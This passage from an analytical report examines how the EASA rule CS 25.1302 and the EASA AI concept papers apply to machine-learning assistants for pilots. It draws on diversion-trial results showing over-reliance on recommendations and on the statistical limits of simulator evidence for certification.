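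Objectives HF-10 to HF-15 cover natural speech. The rule's clarity requirement would also apply to a voice interface, but the rule does not require the system to clear up misunderstandings in conversation. Under HF-11 to HF-13, the system must detect from the pilot's replies or actions that the pilot may have misunderstood, and then resolve the misunderstanding. If an assistant recommends one airport and the pilot starts to enter another with a similar name, the assistant could ask which one the pilot means. It should also take turns in conversation and interrupt only for something more urgent. HF-15 requires the assistant to tell users what it can and cannot do because, according to EASA, fluent speech can make people expect too much of it.

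Later objectives cover fixed phraseology, gestures and combinations of these with screens and keyboards. Pilots must be able to switch natural speech off, and the system must then give them the information in another way. EASA contradicts itself on whether fixed phraseology can replace natural speech. It says fixed phraseology is no substitute when noise or stress degrades speech recognition, but then recommends switching to it when spoken dialogue performs badly. Under HF-25, the system also adapts its means of communication automatically to the pilot's state and the situation. The designer would have to reconcile this with the AMC's guidance to keep modes few and indicate automatic mode changes clearly.

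EASA writes in Issue 2 that AI systems "will soon become teammates". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats AI as a tool and includes avoiding personification among its guiding principles. The agencies are closer than these terms suggest, since EASA keeps the user accountable at Level 2 and also avoids personification by preferring "situation representation" to "situation awareness" for a machine. The practical difference for designers is that a tool has to be usable and predictable, while EASA's Level 2B system must also be able to argue with the pilot and check the pilot's decisions.

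### New errors and a misreading of the rule

EASA expects AI to contribute to errors in six ways:

- Users rely on a system that seldom fails, without understanding its limits.
- The system draws on more information than its user can comprehend, so the user misjudges the result.
- Biased or incomplete data lead to bad decisions.
- The system fails in ways that nobody foresaw and for which users have no training.
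- Users misunderstand new forms of interaction, such as speech.
- Users cannot see how the system works and so cannot verify its output.

These are predictions, and EASA cites no accidents or experiments to support them. The items on data and unforeseen failures describe problems that start with the machine rather than the user. EASA covers the machine's own errors under learning assurance, its process for gaining confidence in a model by controlling the model's data, training and verification.

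EASA also goes through the traditional categories of human error. Errors of commission, in which a user accepts a wrong output without examining it, should become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again from 2A to 2B. Errors of omission can occur when a user thinks the system is responsible for a task that is not on its task list. Mistakes may increase if users misapply the system's solutions. Memory lapses will remain, and users may stop looking up information because they believe the AI "has it covered".

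EASA's AI guidance misstates how CS 25.1302 treats slips, which are actions a person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong button. EASA writes that the rule excludes slips. But clause (d), which EASA quotes in full shortly before, excludes only skill-related errors in controlling the aeroplane manually, so the rule does cover a slip with a touch screen or a switch.

The misreading matters because EASA expects slips to become more significant as pilots acknowledge more outputs and approve more actions. Clause (d) already applies when a pilot presses "accept" but meant to press "reject". An applicant who accepted EASA's remark could leave such errors out of the evidence for a Level 1 assistant, for which CS 25.1302 is the main human factors requirement.

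HF-27 also covers errors in what EASA calls human-AI resource management, by analogy with the crew resource management that pilots learn in training. These include a pilot doing a task assigned to the system, an incomplete cross-check, and a pilot and system having different pictures of the situation. Training and procedures deal with many such errors between two pilots, but HF-27 requires the design to address them too. EASA still expects operators to revise their procedures so that cross-checks remain at least as effective when an AI system replaces one person.

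### Air traffic control has no equivalent rule

The HF objectives also apply to systems for air traffic controllers, but no design rule exists there for them to build on. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the European regulation on air traffic management, covers human factors such as fatigue, stress and psychoactive substances but, according to EASA, does not require human factors work in equipment design. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the change, including its human element, but this may not be a human factors assessment.

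EASA therefore refers applicants to existing assessment methods from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. Even Level 1A is less straightforward in air traffic management than in the cockpit. An applicant told to "use the existing requirements" for a cockpit system can turn to CS 25.1302, but a company that makes a conflict-detection aid for controllers will find only guidance.

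### The AI Act and the draft rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a second source for the new rules. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight. These requirements reach aviation through the EU's basic aviation regulation, which Article 108 of the Act amends. In 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, EASA reported that it had built its concept papers to be compatible with it.

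EASA split the rulemaking into two steps. It first develops general provisions on trustworthy AI for all of aviation, then adapts them to each domain. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025, belongs to the first step. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its title, as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also refers to acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. In Issue 2, EASA had expected a general "Part-AI" at this stage.

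Like Issue 2, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and it includes guidance on human factors, AI assurance and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Its relation to CS 25.1302 is less direct. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that EASA introduces technology-independent requirements rather than adapting existing regulations. The text of the flight-deck rule therefore stays the same during this step. Any change would come in the second step, for which EASA lists "All related Certification Specifications" among the texts it intends to amend.

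EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It keeps operational explainability and the distinction between cooperation at Level 2A and collaboration at Level 2B. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), "human factors for AI" has become "human-centred design", and "human-AI teaming", which covered all of Level 2 in Issue 2, now refers only to Level 2B.

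EASA also adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions. CS 25.1302 is of little use there because it concerns equipment that the crew uses. For Level 3, EASA proposes remote oversight, in which a person steps in after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. CS 25.1302 offers no direct model for either, because it was written for pilots in their normal seats.

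The questions that EASA (2026) suggested to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September still follow the rule's logic. The first group concerns the system's intended function, meaning which task it supports and which decisions or actions it may influence. Applicants answer much the same questions under the AMC to CS 25.1302. EASA also asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

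None of this had yet become a binding AI rule for the flight deck. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The second NPA, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each domain, but it did not appear in EASA's list of recent work. Comments on the new concept paper closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA's consultation page still called it "Proposed Issue 3". A manufacturer with an AI assistant for pilots would therefore most likely have to meet CS 25.1302 as it stands, plus special conditions based on the concept papers.

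## Where the rule's assumptions hold and fail for machine-learning assistants

Suppose the Level 1B diversion assistant in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* compares reachable airports by runway, weather, fuel and flying time, then recommends one and shows the pilots the reasons. How well CS 25.1302 fits such an assistant depends on predictability, intended function, error, the crew's intentions, and the evidence simulator sessions can provide.

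### The argument for new methods

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol (2025) doubts that existing methods are enough, arguing that most human factors assurance predates AI and does not account for it. Requirements such as CS 25.1302 grew out of decades of accidents, incidents and pilots' experience, and AI may change faster than such experience accumulates. Kirwan recalls that "glass cockpits" with electronic displays, the last radical change, at first brought a spate of "automation-assisted accidents". Kirwan places the sharpest break between Levels 2A and 2B, but opaque advice is already a problem at Level 1B.

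Kirwan proposes 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They go beyond a regulator's usual concerns to include staff competence and well-being. HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants in aviation, produced the requirements and has applied them to three prototypes. Design teams found the approach acceptable, but this does not demonstrate that it makes assistants safer.

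In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) used an earlier, 160-question version of this review to examine a tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft use a single runway. Some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that signal a new order. The team also found that a broken connection would stop updates from reaching the controller's screen, and that unannounced flying-school traffic would not enter the sequence automatically.

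In a cockpit, the AMC to CS 25.1302 would already cover the first two problems, since it calls for recognisable feedback when a system changes state or works abnormally. The missing aircraft are harder to deal with because the display works as designed, but the system lacks an input that matters.

The FAA has sponsored separate guidance for tools used on the ground. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers AI that generates alerts, helps diagnose faults or recommends plans in air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. A diversion assistant also recommends plans, but the guidance does not cover cockpit equipment.

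### Trials with pilots

HAIKU's diversion assistant, COMBI, learned from data and proposes up to three airports. The crew can query its choice. Kirwan reports that COMBI takes less than a minute, while a crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. This comparison overstates COMBI's advantage because COMBI's time covers only the calculation, and the pilots still have to judge the result.

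A second HAIKU prototype, FOCUS, helps a single pilot who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. It detects the reaction from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires them to look, and highlights the display that needs attention. In two real-time simulations with airline pilots, it helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly.

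Researchers have also tried using language models to assist pilots. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an adviser that draws on flight simulator data and aircraft manuals, and reports an initial evaluation by professional pilots. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight pilots performed a preflight task in virtual reality, both with guidance that adapted to their mental workload and in two comparison conditions. The results are initial evidence that the system helps manage workload.

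The EU's AI Act does not ban language models. Kirwan overstates the Act in writing that it rules them out of safety-critical systems because they can invent plausible falsehoods. EASA's Issue 2, however, leaves language models to later guidance.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that bears most directly on CS 25.1302. In it, 32 professional pilots used a tablet tool to make diversion decisions in a simulated Airbus A320. The tool scored airports with a hand-tuned formula rather than machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that pilots could not easily work out why one airport ranked above another.

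In one scenario, Hamburg closed and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The formula did not account for other diverted flights, which would also go to Hanover and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information shown in its table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

| Version of the tool | What it showed | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
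|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports after the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted limitations, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights in normal flight, recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as the baseline group to overlook the traffic (one-sided p = 0.02), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39. The increases for the other two versions were not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that recommendations can mislead professionals, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often they do. The pilots also decided without the colleague who would normally cross-check their choice.

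The tool saved no measurable time in this scenario. After an engine failure, the three AI versions shortened decisions by an average of 85 to 119 seconds, much less than the figures for COMBI suggest.

### Can the crew predict a learned model?

Clause (c) concerns a system's visible behaviour rather than its internal logic, so an opaque model can comply in principle. The diversion trial supports this distinction. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the tool considered, for example whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it recommended a particular airport, and only four asked how it weighted the criteria.

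When an autopilot surprises a pilot, it is often because the pilot had not noticed which mode it was in, and the designer can make the mode more visible. A learned model, however, may rank airports well in 99 situations and badly in the hundredth, with no warning and no change of mode for the designer to display.

For a machine-learning assistant, "predictable" has to mean roughly that pilots can learn which factors it considers and when it should decline to answer. They cannot be expected to foresee the recommendation itself, since an assistant whose answer they always knew in advance would be of little use.

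EASA relies partly on learning assurance, which should make bad recommendations rarer but gives the crew no way to tell that the one on the screen is bad. Monitoring comes closer to what clause (c) requires. If the model's training included no short, icy runways, a monitor could detect that such a runway lies outside the operational design domain, and the assistant could withhold its recommendation. The crew would then see a change in the assistant's behavior that they would not see without the monitor.

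Monitoring would probably have missed the problem at Hanover, because the inputs were ordinary and did not include the traffic. A confidence score helps only if it reflects the model's actual error rate, and Zhang and colleagues note that models can be wrong with high confidence.

EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough, and suggests further protection against the remaining risk. A conventional system can take over when monitoring finds a problem with the model's output, or the user can switch the function off. For diversions, an ordinary program could block any airport that is closed, is out of fuel range or has too short a runway, so pilots could count on never seeing one recommended. The program would still let through an airport that meets every limit but is a poor choice, so clause (c) works better for the assistant's limits than for its rankings.

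### Is the intended function specific enough?

Objective HF-02 calls for a system with "the ability to reinforce the end-user individual situation awareness". This wording is nearly the same as "enhance situation awareness", which EASA treats in the AMC as too vague.

The supporting text narrows this a little by specifying that the system should select information that suits the phase of operation, the user's requests and the tasks in progress, and present it by appropriate means, such as speech or graphics. These criteria guide the choice of information but do not identify the decisions that the pilots will base on it, so an applicant who copied HF-02 into a certification plan would still fail the AMC's test.

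However, HF-02 is a design objective, and the applicant can supply the missing detail. For the diversion assistant, the applicant could state that it ranks airports by runway, weather, fuel and flying time, and that pilots use this ranking, along with their own checks of traffic and the airline's preferences, to choose where to divert. The AMC asks what other information the crew will use, and an honest answer would have exposed the gap at Hanover before any pilot flew the scenario.

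Writing the limitation down does not solve the problem, since the pilots in the trial knew the general rule about missing factors and most of those who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The applicant could add traffic to the model or have the assistant display "traffic not considered" beside each recommendation, but either change would need another trial.

A conversational assistant is harder to describe because pilots could ask it about a runway, a passenger's illness or a hydraulic fault, and each question could create a new task for which nobody has evaluated it. The AMC's method starts from a complete list of tasks. To produce one, the applicant would have to restrict the topics or show that the assistant reliably declines questions outside its function.

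### Who made the error when a pilot accepts bad advice?

Accepting a bad recommendation can be a crew error within clause (d), because the AMC includes errors "in some way attributable to, or related to" the equipment's behaviour or the information it presents. Pilots who rely too much on a usually reliable assistant are acting in good faith, and designers can reasonably expect this over-reliance. It is therefore a matter for certification as well as training.

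Applying existing guidance can also reveal some of its causes. In the Hamburg scenario, the tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports in red. Many pilots found the colour hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways acceptable. One said it had drawn attention to Hanover. The AMC discourages extensive use of red for anything other than alerts or potentially unsafe conditions.

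The rule's methods for detecting errors fit machine-learning assistants less well. A pilot can compare a newly entered route with the controller's clearance, but has no correct answer to compare with a recommended airport. To check the advice properly, the pilot has to do much of the work the assistant was meant to save. A confirmation button does little to catch errors, because a pilot who believes the advice will press it.

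The bad recommendation also belongs in the system safety assessment, which the AMC keeps separate from the assessment of crew error. The people doing each assessment could leave the problem to the other group. Safety engineers might rate a bad recommendation as minor because they expect pilots to reject it, while human factors specialists might test only whether pilots can read and select correct recommendations. At Hanover, the formula worked as its designers intended, so an assessment that looked only for malfunctions would have found none.

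The remedy is to connect the two assessments. The applicant could give crews a plausible but wrong recommendation in the simulator, then use the number who accept it as an input to the safety assessment. If most accept it, the applicant can no longer treat the crew as a dependable safeguard. EASA's 2022 memorandum on validating assumed crew responses already provides a basis for this.

The same sessions could be used to compare designs. In the recommendations group, the only two pilots who thought of the traffic had started from their own options rather than the tool's list. Some participants suggested showing recommendations only after the pilots had made their own decision. This would preserve a real cross-check, but in an emergency it could take time the crew does not have.

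### Can a system judge the crew's decisions?

If the manufacturer developed the assistant into a Level 2B teammate, HF-05 and HF-07 would require it to assess the crew's decisions. EASA warns in the AMC that alerting systems may miss an erroneous action because they "cannot know flight crew intent for many operational circumstances".

Even experienced pilots disagree about what a good diversion is. In another scenario from the diversion trial, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Four pilots whom Zhang and colleagues consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 pilots in the trial chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. A system built on the four pilots' judgement would have warned against nearly every decision in the trial, and repeated warnings of that kind would become nuisance alerts.

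EASA partly answers this in the supporting text. A system can project the outcome of the crew's actions and compare it with alternatives in measurable terms, such as time, workload or distance flown, without any information about why the pilots chose an airport. For example, if their plan would leave the aeroplane without enough fuel to land, a warning is valid whatever they intended.

FOCUS works in a similar way, because a standard procedure specifies which instruments matter after a lightning strike. No comparable procedure determines whether a sick passenger is better off in Casablanca or Faro. HF-05 and HF-07 are therefore easier to reconcile with the AMC when the system warns about a calculable danger than when it ranks acceptable choices.

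The system must also speak up effectively. On 28 December 1978, a DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses the accident as a test case, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed. A language model plays the flight engineer, and the captain wants fifteen more minutes before starting the approach.

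In a case set on a ship, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max gave reasons for calling the captain but never offered to make the call. The crew decided to wait until 05:00, when the ship would already be in hurricane-force winds. These conversations were simulated and involved no working crews, but they show that a system can identify a reason to act and still leave a bad decision unchallenged.

### How much can simulator sessions prove?

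The limits of simulator sessions apply to a learned model's own rare errors as well as to the crew's. Suppose crews complete 60 independent runs and the assistant never gives a bad recommendation. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, follows from:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The assistant could therefore fail in almost one diversion in twenty. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, the applicant would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Five crews flying twelve scenarios each provide fewer than 60 independent runs, because each crew's decisions resemble one another and the crew learns from earlier runs.

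The chance that a crew follows bad advice is the chance that the model gives bad advice multiplied by the chance that the crew accepts it. Estimating these two chances separately is more manageable. Engineers can estimate the first by running the model on thousands of stored situations without pilots. Crew sessions then need to estimate only the second, using recommendations that researchers have deliberately made wrong.

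Both estimates have weaknesses. Six of eight pilots is 75 per cent, but with such a small group the true share could be from about 41 to 93 per cent. The stored situations must resemble real diversions, and somebody has to decide which answers are right. If the test data omitted traffic, as the tool did, Hanover would always count as correct.

Trial results may not hold after approval as pilots come to trust the assistant. Pilots are somewhat cautious with a new assistant in the simulator, but they may check it less after a year of good advice. If an improved model gives bad advice half as often but pilots become twice as likely to accept bad advice, they will follow it as often as before. Zhang and colleagues began with a scenario in which the tool performed well to establish trust, but each session lasted only about 90 minutes. An applicant could recruit pilots who have used a prototype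 for months, although this would make trials slower and more expensive.

Updates raise a further problem, because retraining a model to add airports, for instance, can alter its recommendations for airports it already covered. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. EASA's Issue 2 covers only the fixed kind, but a manufacturer may still replace a fixed model with a retrained one. The screen would look the same, so a statement of similarity could support the interface but not the new model's advice. The manufacturer could run both versions on the same stored situations and examine every recommendation that changed.

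EASA also expects organisations to keep assessing safety from operational data once a system is in service. These data could eventually cover far more cases than any simulator programme and show whether pilots accept advice more readily over time. Ordinary incident reports would not be enough, because a crew that follows a poor recommendation and lands safely may have nothing to report. Airlines would have to record what the assistant recommended and what the pilots chose, then check both against what happened at the airport.
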